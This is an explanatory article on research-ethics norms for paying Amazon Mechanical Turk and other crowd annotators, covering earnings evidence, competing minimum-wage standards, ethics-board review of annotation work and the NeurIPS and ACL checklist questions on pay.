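# Research ethics norms for paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and other crowd annotators

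## How are crowdworkers paid, and what counts as fair pay?

Crowdwork consists of small, paid tasks that people do through an online platform, usually as independent contractors. Researchers hire many crowdworkers to label images and text, judge the outputs of language models, answer surveys, and take part in psychology experiments. For most of the past two decades, the best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which Amazon opened in 2005 and closed on September 30, 2026. Much of the evidence on what crowdworkers earn and many of the rules of thumb about what researchers should pay come from MTurk, so its history still matters to anyone hiring annotators elsewhere.

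### How MTurk worked

A requester, meaning a researcher or company, posted a batch of Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs). Each HIT was a self-contained job, such as tagging a photo or filling in a questionnaire. The requester wrote the instructions, set a fixed price per HIT and decided who could take it, for instance only workers with an approval rate above 95%. After a worker accepted a HIT and submitted the work, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*. The worker was paid on approval, and the requester could add a bonus. A worker who gave up partway could "return" the HIT, which earned no pay but did not affect the worker's record.

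When a requester rejected a task, the worker lost the payment and their approval rate fell, which could shut them out of other requesters' tasks. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, requesters promised not to reject work "without good cause", but Amazon took no responsibility for settling disputes, and workers could do little except write to the requester. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls mass rejections of completed work and account suspensions by faulty algorithms. She relied on MTurk as a full-time job and later became an organizer with Turkopticon, a worker-run group that began in 2008 as a tool for rating requesters.

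The same agreement made every worker an independent contractor, so minimum-wage law did little for them. The US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour covers employees, not contractors. The law leaves contractors to negotiate their own pay, but on MTurk the requester posted a price that workers could only accept or decline. Contractors also went without sick leave and injury compensation. Labor scholars dispute whether the label fits this kind of work, but requesters and platforms have treated workers as contractors.

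MTurk no longer serves researchers. Amazon stopped taking new customers on July 30, 2026, and told existing users in late August that they had about a month left. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) gave requesters until October 30 to review outstanding work and pay bonuses, and any work they had not reviewed was approved automatically. A researcher who now discovers that an old study underpaid people can't correct the pay through the platform, though the transaction records stay available until January 28, 2027. The work has moved to other platforms. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer competitors. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organizer, adds Outlier, Appen and Telus in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*.

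### What workers earned

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) has the most detailed record of MTurk earnings. It uses logs from a browser plug-in that 2,676 workers had chosen to install. The plug-in recorded when each worker accepted, submitted or returned a task (called a HIT) between September 2014 and January 2017, and the resulting data include the price and duration of 3.8 million HITs. The median worker earned between $1.77 and $2.11 an hour, depending on how the researchers treated overlapping HITs and the gaps between HITs. Only about 4% of workers averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. The paper also reports a median of $3.18 an hour across stretches of work, which shouldn't be quoted as the typical worker's wage.

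Unpaid time explains part of the result. Workers returned 13% of the HITs in the logs, and these took up nearly a third of the logged hours. The logs don't show why workers gave up on them. Half of the returned HITs lasted under 30 seconds but the average was over six minutes, so some of that time was probably a browser tab left open. Rejected work directly accounted for little of the unpaid time, since requesters rejected only 0.6% of the HITs whose outcome the plug-in captured. But workers may have returned HITs they had doubts about to avoid a rejection, so this figure may understate the effect of rejection.

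Two other estimates also imply that unpaid time lowers the hourly wage, by roughly a quarter. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on how to document the people behind annotated datasets, cites both. In a report by Janine Berg, crowdworkers did 18 minutes of unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every paid hour. In a later MTurk study, the median wage fell from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour after the researchers counted invisible labor.

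Low pay was spread unevenly across requesters. The average requester in the logs paid $11.58 an hour and the median requester $4.57, but a few low-paying requesters posted very large numbers of HITs. One requester posted 405,709. Data transcription, which made up a large share of the work, paid a median of $1.24 an hour. Survey tasks, the kind many academics post, paid a median of $4.88 an hour and a mean of $9.30.

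Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) gave a very different account of the platform in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* They argued that critics had relied on anecdotes and self-selected samples, and they ran two surveys of US workers, in December 2019 and March 2020, with 4,094 respondents in total. They drew people at random from a list of recently active workers and balanced the sample by experience. About 56% of respondents to the first survey called MTurk a form of paid leisure, and 7.5% called it full-time work. One in five used the money for essential living expenses. Nine in ten were satisfied with the level of stress. In the second survey, workers said on average that 85% of requesters had treated them honestly and fairly, compared with 74% of employers elsewhere.

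Even in this study, about 65% of workers said they were underpaid, compared with 43% of Americans whom Gallup asked about their own jobs. Moss and colleagues also calculated wages from 26 million completed assignments and found that the mean hourly wage rose from $5.48 in late 2015 to $6.85 by the end of 2019.

All the authors are affiliated with CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run studies on MTurk and other platforms. They disclose this and published their data and materials. The company also supplied the list of workers and the wage records, so the commercial tie extends to the evidence. The surveys are still worth using because their sampling is better than that of most earlier work, but the tie is a reason to look at what they measure.

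Because the surveys count each worker equally, they can mislead about who does most of the work. Over a third of the target sample had completed fewer than 100 HITs. Turkopticon's organizers cite studies suggesting that the most productive tenth of workers did perhaps 80% of the tasks. Most people on MTurk could therefore have been occasional workers even if regular workers did most of the tasks. Still, fewer than 20% of even the most experienced group in the survey described MTurk as full-time work, which is evidence against the idea of a platform full of people with no other job.

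The wage records measure time more narrowly, from when a worker begins a HIT to when they finish it, so they exclude time spent searching for tasks or working on tasks that were later abandoned. They also cover only studies that researchers ran through CloudResearch, which leaves out most of the low-paid bulk transcription in the plug-in logs.

Moss and colleagues also have a statistical objection to the $2 figure. A median across tasks doesn't reflect the occasional well-paid one: someone who does nine $1 tasks and one $20 task has a median of $1 and a mean of $2.90. This is a sound objection to medians across tasks, but Hara and colleagues got their per-worker figure by adding up everything each person earned, then taking the median across people. The average wage was also low. Their workers earned about $96 each, or roughly $256,000 together, in some 98,400 hours once overlapping tasks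 are merged, which is about $2.60 an hour.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from which tasks and which minutes each group counted. Research studies paid clearly more than tasks on the platform as a whole, but even the highest average in the CloudResearch records was below the federal minimum wage, and that average leaves out the unpaid time workers spent searching for tasks.

### From market price to pay norms

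Psychologists have long paid volunteers a token sum for their time and expenses. Gleibs (2016), in *Are all "research fields" equal?*, argued that this custom suits MTurk poorly because a sizeable number of people there take part to earn an income and expect a wage. In 2014, a group of MTurk workers used Dynamo, a site for collective action by MTurk workers, to write guidelines for academic requesters, which Turkopticon (2014) now hosts and is updating. The group wrote that many workers regarded 10 cents a minute ($6 an hour) as the lowest ethical rate. This was already below the federal minimum wage, and the group presented it as a floor with "excellent arguments to pay more". Individual workers' ideas of fair pay ranged from $6 to $22 an hour.

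The guidelines cover more than the rate, because workers can still end up underpaid when the rate is decent. They advise requesters to overestimate how long a task will take, since people who know a task well underestimate how long it takes newcomers. They also advise paying everyone who completes a screening survey, approving work within about a week and rejecting it only as a last resort. If a task takes longer than expected, the guidelines say the requester should send bonuses. One requester did this in July 2014, using Washington state's minimum wage of $9.32 an hour as the target.

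In *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, Williamson (2016) brought the argument to political science. She drew on her own use of MTurk and addressed departments and journal editors as well as individual researchers. A wage pledge was also proposed, in which researchers would publicly promise to pay at least a minimum rate. A pledge binds only the people who sign it, and someone must still decide which minimum applies and which minutes count as working time.

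In 2018 a group of crowdwork researchers proposed that requesters pay at least the minimum wage at their own location. They reasoned that most crowdworkers do the work for money, that ethical duties to research participants often go beyond legal requirements, and that workers had asked for this. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later put a similar rule in its code of ethics, and some ethics boards also set pay rules.

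### Four standards for the hourly rate

One standard for fair pay is the minimum wage where the researcher is. It's easy to apply because requesters know their local minimum and need no information about the worker. It also removes the temptation to save money by sending the work to a poorer country. But pay then depends on the requester's location, which has nothing to do with the work. Two laboratories posting identical HITs could owe different amounts, and one in a low-wage country could pay an American worker very little and still comply. A US researcher who follows the federal minimum may also pay less than the legal minimum in the worker's state.

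One standard is **the minimum wage where the worker is located**. It comes closest to what the law would require if the worker were a local employee, and it reflects local living costs. But requesters need to know where workers are to apply it, and it produces unequal pay for the same task within a single study. It also gives requesters a financial incentive to recruit where wages are lowest. Turkopticon's *Fair payment* suggests a compromise in which a requester who opens a task to the whole world should pay "the same wage in India as they do in Indiana", while one who recruits only in emerging economies may pay what counts as fair there. Requesters would still have an incentive to recruit only in those economies.

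A **living wage** is an hourly rate that would cover the basic costs of life in a given place, and it usually exceeds the legal minimum. The case for paying it is especially strong for contractors, who pay for their own computers, electricity, health care and self-employment tax. An employee on the minimum wage has some of those costs covered. A living wage is hard to calculate because it depends on the worker's location and household size, and a requester rarely knows either. Requesters on a fixed budget who pay it must also recruit fewer participants or collect fewer labels per item, which can weaken a study.

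**The platform's going rate.** This is the weakest of the four ethical standards because it can't be used to detect underpayment that is widespread. The rate is also partly a product of what researchers do. A survey from 2008 and 2009 put average MTurk earnings below $2 an hour, and researchers cited it as grounds for paying about that much. The people who ran the survey eventually asked everyone to stop citing it. Defenders of the going rate can point out that nobody has to accept a HIT, and that most of the workers surveyed by Moss and colleagues preferred MTurk at their current earnings to a retail or food-service job at typical pay. Flexibility is valuable to people who are ill or have children at home. But Kauffman, who started on MTurk after a life-altering illness, writes that she "had no meaningful choice".

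The choice makes a large difference to the price of a single task:

| Basis for the rate | Dollars per hour | Price of a 10-minute HIT |
|---|---|---|
| Median worker's earnings, 2014–2017 (Hara and colleagues, lowest estimate) | 1.77 | $0.30 |
| Workers' floor of 2014 (Turkopticon) | 6.00 | $1.00 |
| Mean for CloudResearch studies, late 2019 (Moss and colleagues) | 6.85 | $1.14 |
| US federal minimum | 7.25 | $1.21 |
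| Washington state minimum, 2014 | 9.32 | $1.55 |
| Top of workers' own range, 2014 (Turkopticon) | 22.00 | $3.67 |

For a researcher in a rich country who recruits internationally, the minimum wage where the researcher is based is probably the most defensible starting point, mainly because it is hard to manipulate. If the researcher knows that the worker's minimum wage is higher, paying that instead removes the most obvious objection.

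### A worked example

Suppose a researcher expects a labeling task to take 10 minutes and wants to pay the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The researcher therefore pays $1.21 per HIT. If workers actually need 15 minutes, they earn $4.84 an hour. If they also spend 3 minutes finding the task, they earn $4.03 an hour.

At $7.25 an hour, fair pay for 18 minutes is $2.18, so the researcher owes each worker a bonus of $0.97 on top of the original $1.21. The 18 minutes include a modest allowance of 3 minutes for searching. At Berg's rate of 18 unpaid minutes per paid hour, a 15-minute task would involve 4.5 unpaid minutes, and the original payment would work out to $3.72 an hour.

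In this example, miscounting the time affected the hourly wage more than choosing the wrong minimum wage would have. Going from 10 minutes to 18 cut the hourly wage by 44%, while moving from the federal minimum to Washington's 2014 rate would have raised it by 29%. A statement that workers received "minimum wage" therefore means little without the time estimate behind it. The obvious way to get that estimate is to run a pilot with paid workers.

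Even when a researcher estimates the time accurately, some workers can earn less than the minimum wage, because a HIT pays a flat price and people work at different speeds. Three workers who need 6, 10 and 20 minutes for the $1.21 task earn $12.10, $7.26 and $3.63 an hour. The median worker earns the minimum wage, but the slowest earns only half of it. Pricing by the average time, 12 minutes, raises the payment to $1.45 and the slowest worker's wage to only $4.35 an hour. Slower workers may be new to the platform, have a disability, or be reading the instructions carefully, as the researcher wants.

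Turkopticon suggests basing bonuses on the mean or median completion time, which is practical but underpays many of the slower workers. A requester can instead set the price by the time a slow but conscientious worker needs, which gives faster workers a higher hourly rate. Topping up each worker's pay according to logged minutes is more exact, but it also pays for breaks and for time when the task is left open in a forgotten tab, so it needs a cap.

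A bonus on one task does not compensate workers for the earlier work they did to qualify for it. Requesters who wanted reliable annotators often admitted only workers with a long record of approved HITs, and newcomers had to build that record on whatever tasks were open to them. In the plug-in logs, tasks that required a minimum number of approved HITs paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.45 for tasks with no entry requirement. Several other requirements were also associated with higher pay, but tasks that screened on approval rate, the most common requirement, paid a median of $2.30 an hour.

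*Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) estimated that a worker needed about 2.25 months of full-time, poorly paid work to qualify for better-paid tasks. The estimate is rough because it draws on workers' forum discussions and the advice researchers receive about screening, rather than records of individual careers. Even if the figure is imprecise, a requester who pays well above the minimum for every minute of a study can still rely on months of work underpaid by others to screen workers. Kummerfeld also tested the screening rule on two language-annotation tasks and found that requesters could ease the burden on workers and still collect good data.

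## When does paid crowdwork need review by an ethics board?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university, that reviews research on people before it begins. Some boards set minimum pay for crowdworkers. But researchers only have to submit a study if the people in it count as human subjects, and specialists disagree about whether annotators do.

*Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell et al., 2021) traces ethics board review to medical abuses such as the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, US researchers observed 399 Black men with syphilis and left them untreated even after an effective treatment became available. In 1978 a national commission responded with the Belmont Report, whose three principles still guide ethics boards. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means weighing a study's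 benefits against its risks, and justice means sharing both fairly among the people who might take part.

The Belmont Report became the basis of the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on human-subjects research. The government first published the rule in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017. The revised version was still in force in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The rule binds only institutions that take federal funds or have agreed to follow it, though nearly all US universities apply it to all their research on people. A company that pays for data labeling with its own money usually doesn't have to follow it.

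### The definition of a human subject

Under the Common Rule, research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual *about whom* someone doing such research does at least one of two things:

- (i) obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyzes it; or
- (ii) obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information.

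An intervention is a physical procedure or a change that the researcher makes to the person or their surroundings. Interaction covers any communication, so posting a HIT and collecting the answers counts as interaction. Since researchers nearly always use the answers, most academic crowdwork meets clause (i), except perhaps the requirement that the information be "about" the worker.

The rule does not define that word. The University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025) advises that what people think about something, or how they do it, is usually information about them, while facts unrelated to them are not. In one of its examples, a researcher asks, "How does your hospital respond to confidentiality breaches?" The answer is about the person if the researcher wants to know how many employees can answer correctly, but not if the researcher wants to learn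 the hospital's procedures.

A study can end up in one of three positions:

| Outcome | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Not human-subjects research | The project is not research, or no one in it meets the definition | Depends on the university; some let researchers decide |
| Exempt research | The study has human subjects but fits a low-risk category in the rule | The IRB, or an official the university names |
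| Expedited or full review | The study has human subjects and no exemption fits | The IRB |

Researchers still have to describe an "exempt" study and wait for a decision, although many people misread the word as permission to skip the board. This usually takes less work and time than a full review. One exemption fits a good deal of crowdwork. It covers harmless tasks that adults agree to in advance, if the researcher records answers without identifying anyone or if disclosing the answers would not expose the person to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation.

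Expedited review is for studies that pose no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine tests. Washington lets researchers decide for themselves that most projects fall outside the definition and advises them to keep the completed worksheet for journals and conferences. Other universities send all crowdsourced research to the board as a precaution.

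### Four annotation tasks

Shmueli and colleagues sorted the crowdwork in papers from three leading language-technology conferences into three types. Evaluation, such as scoring a model's output, made up 43% of tasks. Labeling existing data made up 34%, and production, where workers write something new, made up 23%. The type of task affects how much workers reveal about themselves, but it doesn't determine their legal status.

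Labeling objects in photos is objective labeling, where the labels describe the photos and the right answer does not depend on who gives it. Under the University of Washington's guidance, this would normally not be human-subjects research. The same project could well count as such research at Loyola University, which considers only whether the researcher will publish the data and whether the methods involve interaction with participants. A labeling project can also change status partway through. For example, MTurk gave requesters the time each worker took, and a researcher who decides to publish an analysis of how speed affects accuracy has begun to study the workers.

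Whether rating a chatbot's answers counts as research on human subjects depends partly on what workers are asked. Checking whether the chatbot gave the right date for a treaty is close to labeling a photo. Choosing the friendlier of two answers gives the researcher the worker's opinion, which Washington would usually treat as information about the worker. Similarly, Washington counts students as subjects when they think aloud while trying out a computer program, even if the researcher cares only about the program. Many rating studies of this kind would probably be exempt.

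Boards have also begun to ask separate questions about AI. Since May 2026 the University of Michigan has asked applicants to describe the AI tools in their studies, and Emory University (2026) says it looks for AI risks that could change participants' protections. In a study where workers rate a chatbot's responses, one such risk is that the chatbot produces something disturbing.

Shmueli and colleagues consider production tasks, such as writing dialogue, the most likely to expose sensitive information. If workers invent a customer-service call and the researcher only trains a model on it, the dialogue comes from the workers but isn't obviously about them. But in a study by Hayati and colleagues, one worker recommended a movie to another, and the researchers analyzed which ways of communicating succeeded. Those workers were human subjects, even though the team also used its findings to train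 a dialogue system.

A study of how annotators' politics affects their labels is the clearest of the four cases. The researcher asks annotators about their political views and tests whether those views predict which posts they call hateful. The data and the analysis are both about the annotators, so the study needs to go to a board. It may still be exempt if the researcher keeps nothing that identifies anyone. Storing political views beside worker IDs would give the board a reason to look more closely, because a leak could harm an annotator's reputation or job prospects.

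The hateful posts are a separate risk, and photo labelers can face a similar one if the photos are violent. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, arranged stress-relieving activities for people annotating broadcast news after reports of nightmares about the work. So annotators can be at risk even in a project that no board has to review.

### Is paid labeling just a job?

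Many people in language technology regard paid labeling as ordinary work. Shmueli and colleagues quote Carnegie Mellon teaching slides from 2020, where students could read that "paid labeling does not require IRB approval" because it is not an experiment with human subjects. They also quote a 2017 paper in which Benton and colleagues reasoned that researchers who have training data annotated are not studying the annotators' actions.

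Kaushik, Lipton and London make the most careful case for a version of this view in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2023). They hold that workers are human subjects when the data and the analysis are about them, but extra labor for the research team when they supply data about something else.

They first argue that a task's classification shouldn't depend on who does it. Researchers often label small datasets themselves and hire crowdworkers for larger ones. If the task is the same, either both groups are subjects or both are part of the research team. Researchers labeling their own data are not experimenting on themselves, so crowdworkers doing the same task aren't subjects either. And if producing useful information were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory assistant would be one.

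This seems to be a correct reading of the definition, but it leaves out a difference in power. A researcher chose the project and can change it, while a crowdworker has to accept the requester's terms. Kaushik and colleagues answer that employment status can change what people are entitled to without changing the activity itself, and that labor and workplace-safety rules should protect those who are not subjects. Crowdworkers usually lack much of that protection because they are contractors. Classifying annotators as staff can therefore remove ethics board review without giving them the rights of employees.

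Workers can be both annotators and research subjects in the same project. In an experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, one group wrote reading-comprehension questions for 15 cents each. A second group earned another 15 cents for every question that fooled a model. The team compared the two groups' questions to learn how each setup affected the workers, which made the workers research subjects. It also used the questions as training data.

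Shmueli and colleagues call it a gray area whether crowdworkers are human subjects, and warn that a blanket rule could put university researchers at a disadvantage to those in industry. Kaushik and colleagues wrongly attribute to them the view that all crowdworkers are human subjects. The two groups do seem to disagree about worker IDs. Shmueli and colleagues argue that an MTurk worker ID is identifiable private information because it links to the person's account, and that obtaining it is enough to require an initial review. Clause (ii) supports them if read literally. But on that reading, an assistant whose name is on the payroll could also be a subject, and it is hard to believe anyone intended that. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by not storing the IDs, or by replacing them with codes that nobody can trace back.

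Shmueli and colleagues also correct several beliefs that lead researchers to skip review:

- Paying people does not take them outside research ethics, since paying research subjects is standard practice.
- Collecting no names does not settle the matter, because clause (i) can apply to anonymous data. MTurk answers were not reliably anonymous anyway. The worker ID also appeared elsewhere on Amazon, so a web search could lead to product reviews the person had written.
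- A study can need review even if nobody plans to publish it. Student coursework is an exception, but universities differ on what happens if the student later wants to use the data. Michigan allowed students to apply afterwards, while Winthrop University warned that they might have to collect the data again.

### A gap between collecting and analyzing

Machine-learning researchers often release a dataset so that others can find uses for it. In 2018, Williams and colleagues published a large collection of sentence pairs with anonymized worker identifiers. Geva and colleagues later used such identifiers to train models that predicted which worker had written a given text. Kaushik and colleagues doubt that either project needed IRB review, because the first team did not analyze the workers and the second neither interacted with them nor held identifiable data. If one team had done both, review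 would have been required.

A team could also create this gap on purpose by collecting data under one protocol, removing the identifiers and then studying the workers under another. Anonymizing the data lowers the risk of exposure, but it can't make up for treating people badly or telling them too little during collection.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to clause (i), so that a team would need approval before collecting and publishing data that others could use to study the workers. They also want boards to consider a series of linked studies together, because a team could still split its own work in two. They ask the federal Office for Human Research Protections to explain what "about" means, and ask researchers to return to the board when their research questions change.

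The "releases" proposal could require review for more projects than the present rule does on its authors' reading. Almost any dataset that records which worker produced which label, even one of labeled bicycle images, can be used to study those workers. Many projects would then need review unless the researchers removed the links between workers and labels, which other researchers use to detect annotator bias.

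### What boards do about pay

An ethics board may review a study without examining the wage. In Brookings' *Can crowdsourcing be ethical?*, a former Harvard graduate student recalls paying hundreds of Americans living in poverty about $2 an hour, with the ethics board's approval. After learning how little the respondents earned, the researcher sent bonuses to more than 1,400 people, at modest cost, to bring their pay up to $10 an hour. For example, raising the payment for a three-minute survey from 20 to 50 cents for 800 people costs an extra $240, before platform fees.

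The federal regulations set no pay rates. Boards have long had reason to worry that high payments could create undue influence, where an offer is so attractive that it distorts a person's judgment about taking part. The Common Rule lists economically disadvantaged people among those who may be vulnerable to undue influence. A board could therefore conclude that researchers should offer crowdworkers less because they are poor.

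The argument against keeping pay low is that it exploits people who need the money. Benbunan-Fich (2023) also points out that payment becomes a problem when it leads people to overlook risks, and most online behavioral research carries little risk. Paying $15 an hour for a survey about shopping, for example, doesn't lead workers to overlook any danger. The worry is more serious for someone sorting violent images, but a lower wage wouldn't make the images less harmful. A board could protect that person better by limiting exposure and making it easy to stop.

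Federal policy on this may change. The newsletter article *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), which is critical of the plan, reported in September that the US health department was drafting a proposal to redefine undue influence. The department also wants to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities". It had not yet published the proposal, so the effect on crowdwork is unclear.

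A university or college can set stricter terms on its own. Since 2019, Earlham College in Indiana has required researchers to pay online participants at least the minimum wage, and its example uses the federal rate. It encourages them to pay more and suggests a "fair wage" of $12.88 an hour, which is the 2019 poverty level for a family of four, $25,750, divided by 2,000 working hours. Several students who are not running the study must first complete the task so that the time estimate is realistic.

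Earlham's policy also requires researchers to tell the board, before the study begins, what reasons they will use for rejecting work, and they may not reject it for any others. If an answer is unusable for a reason they didn't foresee, they can leave it out of the analysis but must still pay for it. Where the platform allows it, they must set work to be approved automatically within three days. Workers receive the board's email address, and repeated complaints can lead to a misconduct allegation or a refusal to approve further online studies.

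These rules apply even to exempt studies, but only when researchers recruit research subjects. If Earlham treats a photo-labeling job as outside human-subjects research, the pay floor doesn't cover it. Most boards seem to do less than Earlham's. Benbunan-Fich searched the websites of 146 leading US research universities and found guidance on crowdsourcing at 24, 13 of which stated conditions for payment. BYU's *Crowdsourcing Platforms* asks researchers to explain when they would withhold pay and how they would handle disputes, but it sets no minimum rate.

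### Paying people who quit

The Common Rule requires consent forms to state that subjects can stop at any time "without penalty or loss of benefits". But MTurk paid only for submitted work. The University of North Texas put both rules into one consent template, which said that workers could withdraw at any time but had to reach the final screen to get the code they needed for payment.

Benbunan-Fich argues that researchers owe nothing to workers who quit a study early, if the terms were clear. In her view, these workers give up a future gain rather than losing money they have already earned, and their approval rate stays the same. She considers three kinds of partial payment and finds a fault in each. A flat fee rewards people who consent and then quit immediately. Payment by time rewards those who leave the page open, and payment by progress requires researchers to divide the study into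 stages. Money spent on unfinished answers also leaves less for people who complete the study.

Her argument assumes that researchers pay fairly and describe the task accurately. Yet one reason she gives for quitting is discovering that the pay doesn't match the effort. If the researcher's time estimate was wrong, withholding all payment makes the worker bear the cost of that mistake. Refusing to pay workers who quit is hardest to defend when the material is upsetting, because someone who is nearly finished has to choose between stopping and getting paid.

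Paying only on completion is probably acceptable for a five-minute survey with an honest time estimate. Longer or more distressing studies need some partial payment, and one simple way to provide it is to split them into separately paid parts. Some universities leave the choice to researchers. Notre Dame's template, for example, has one option with no payment for incomplete work and another with partial payment.

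### The charge of a double morality

Molina, Tubaro and colleagues (2023), in *Research Ethics in the Age of Digital Platforms*, accuse researchers of applying a "double morality" by respecting the rights of people who take part in person but giving online workers weaker protection. The team interviewed 57 Spanish-speaking microworkers, 21 of them in Venezuela. One man in Peru described earning about $8 to $10 for 18 or 19 hours of work. Venezuelan workers said a platform limited them to a tenth of the places on each task, so some got up before dawn to compete for those places.

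Molina and colleagues argue that consent means less when the participants are microworkers. Standard research ethics assumes that people volunteer and can leave without consequences, but microworkers need the money and lose a chance to improve their success score when they quit. They want ethics boards to treat microworkers as vulnerable by default. Researchers would have to show that there is no suitable alternative to using microworkers, much as they do before experimenting on animals, and low cost would not be an acceptable reason.

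The interviews are good evidence of hardship, though they overrepresent full-time workers and Venezuelans. They are weaker evidence about ethics boards, because the criticism of boards is based mainly on comparing ethics codes with working conditions. The proposed remedy could also hurt the workers. Molina and colleagues acknowledge that academic tasks often pay better than other microwork, so workers would lose some of their better-paid tasks if researchers left the platforms. They reply that workers' willingness to take part doesn't justify recruiting them, but also say that researchers who do recruit them should act as temporary employers and pay at least the minimum wage.

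Their own study shows how hard that is to apply. They paid Latin American interviewees $7 for about 45 minutes, at a time when Venezuela's minimum wage had fallen as low as $3.50 a month. A board that looked only at the local minimum wage would have accepted a few cents, while a board worried about undue influence might have objected to $7 because it equaled two months' pay at that wage.

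## What must authors tell NeurIPS and ACL about pay?

Researchers who don't need an ethics board's approval must still answer questions about annotators' pay when they submit a paper to NeurIPS or to a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology. Both organizations include these questions in a paper checklist, which covers methods and ethics. NeurIPS sets a minimum wage but asks for few details about pay, while ACL asks authors to explain why the pay was fair without setting a minimum.

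### The NeurIPS question

NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, that year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), wrote that they wanted authors to think about responsible research while writing, and at least to document any problems they hadn't solved. They drew on earlier efforts, including the ethics review questions of NAACL, ACL's North American conference. Bender (2024), who co-chaired ethics review at NAACL 2021, reports that those questions included whether a paper describes how annotators received fair pay and how the authors determined that the pay was fair.

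The first NeurIPS checklist instead asked whether authors had included two amounts, the "estimated hourly wage" and the total they spent on paying participants (quoted in Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023, *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*). With both figures, a reader can check the time estimate behind the wage. Suppose a team reports $10 an hour and a total of $5,000, excluding platform fees, for 60,000 labels. That comes to 500 hours, or 30 seconds per label. A reader who tries the task and needs a minute per label has reason to suspect that workers earned about $5 an hour.

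The current question no longer mentions an hourly wage, though authors can still report one. In its paper template, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the paper includes the instructions given to participants, "as well as details about compensation (if any)". The same team could now write that it paid about 8 cents per label and answer "yes".

### Which country's minimum wage?

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). The Code requires researchers who use crowdsourcing or contract work to respect the minimum hourly rate "in the region where the work is carried out". The natural reading is that the worker's location determines the rate.

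The 2026 template's guidance on the pay question gives a different floor, the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". NeurIPS's web page of checklist guidelines tells authors to pay at least "the minimum wage in your country". Both cite the Code of Ethics for this rule, but the Code doesn't contain it. NeurIPS (2026) reprints the Code's original wording in its handbook for authors and reviewers, so authors received conflicting instructions that year.

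A US team might hire workers in India for 10,000 tasks of 10 minutes each. Under the checklist guidance, the team would owe the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, which is $1.21 per task, or $12,100 in all. Under the Code, the team would have to look up the Indian rate, which varies by state and type of work. If that rate were $1 an hour, a figure chosen for illustration, the team would owe 17 cents per task, or $1,700 in all.

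If the team paid $2 an hour, it would comply with the Code and could truthfully answer "yes" to question 9 of the checklist, on whether the research conforms to the Code "in every respect". But under the guidance for question 14, that pay would violate the Code.

| Who hires whom | Minimum under the Code of Ethics | Minimum under the checklist guidance |
|---|---|---|
| US team, workers in India | Local Indian rate | $7.25 |
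| Indian team, workers in the US | $7.25, or the state minimum if higher | Indian rate |
| US team, workers in a US state with a higher minimum | State minimum | $7.25 |

The template's term "data collector" is also ambiguous. If a US laboratory hires an Indian company to recruit and manage annotators, the term could refer to either one. The web page instead says "your country", which clearly means the author's. This wording is also the closest to the 2018 proposal that requesters pay the minimum wage at their own location.

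The Code should probably take precedence, because the guidance is supposed to restate it. But a reviewer who has read only the template might object to anything below $7.25. Until NeurIPS corrects one of the texts, authors can satisfy both by paying whichever minimum is higher. They still have to decide whether to count the time workers spend finding tasks, since neither rule defines working time.

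### ACL asks for a justification

In *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, the program chairs of NAACL 2022, a natural language processing (NLP) conference, required authors to complete a checklist for their papers to be eligible. Earlier organizers had found that reviewers raised ethical problems inconsistently and often late, and the chairs hoped the checklist would help. They based it largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and added material from two earlier NLP checklists, one on responsible data use and the other on reporting experiments.

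Question D2 in ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* has two parts. Authors must say whether they reported how they recruited and paid participants, and whether they discussed if the payment is "adequate given the participants' demographic (e.g., country of residence)". The accompanying guidance asks for:

- the platform, or a description of the students if the annotators were students, including whether they received money or course credit;
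- the amount paid for each task, including bonuses;
- how the authors estimated the time a task would take;
- how they set the wage and decided that it was fair.

In question D4, authors state whether an ethics review board approved the data collection or determined that it was exempt. Other questions cover the instructions, consent and the annotators' demographics.

Suppose the US team pays its Indian workers 50 cents for a 10-minute task, or $3 an hour. To follow ARR's guidance, it must explain how it estimated the 10 minutes and why $3 is adequate where the workers live. This gives reviewers much more to examine than the current NeurIPS question does. But ARR's guidance sets no minimum wage, so authors could defend their rate by pointing to what other requesters pay. At NeurIPS, paying below the floor is a definite breach, but reviewers can't detect it without an hourly figure, which the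 conference no longer asks for.

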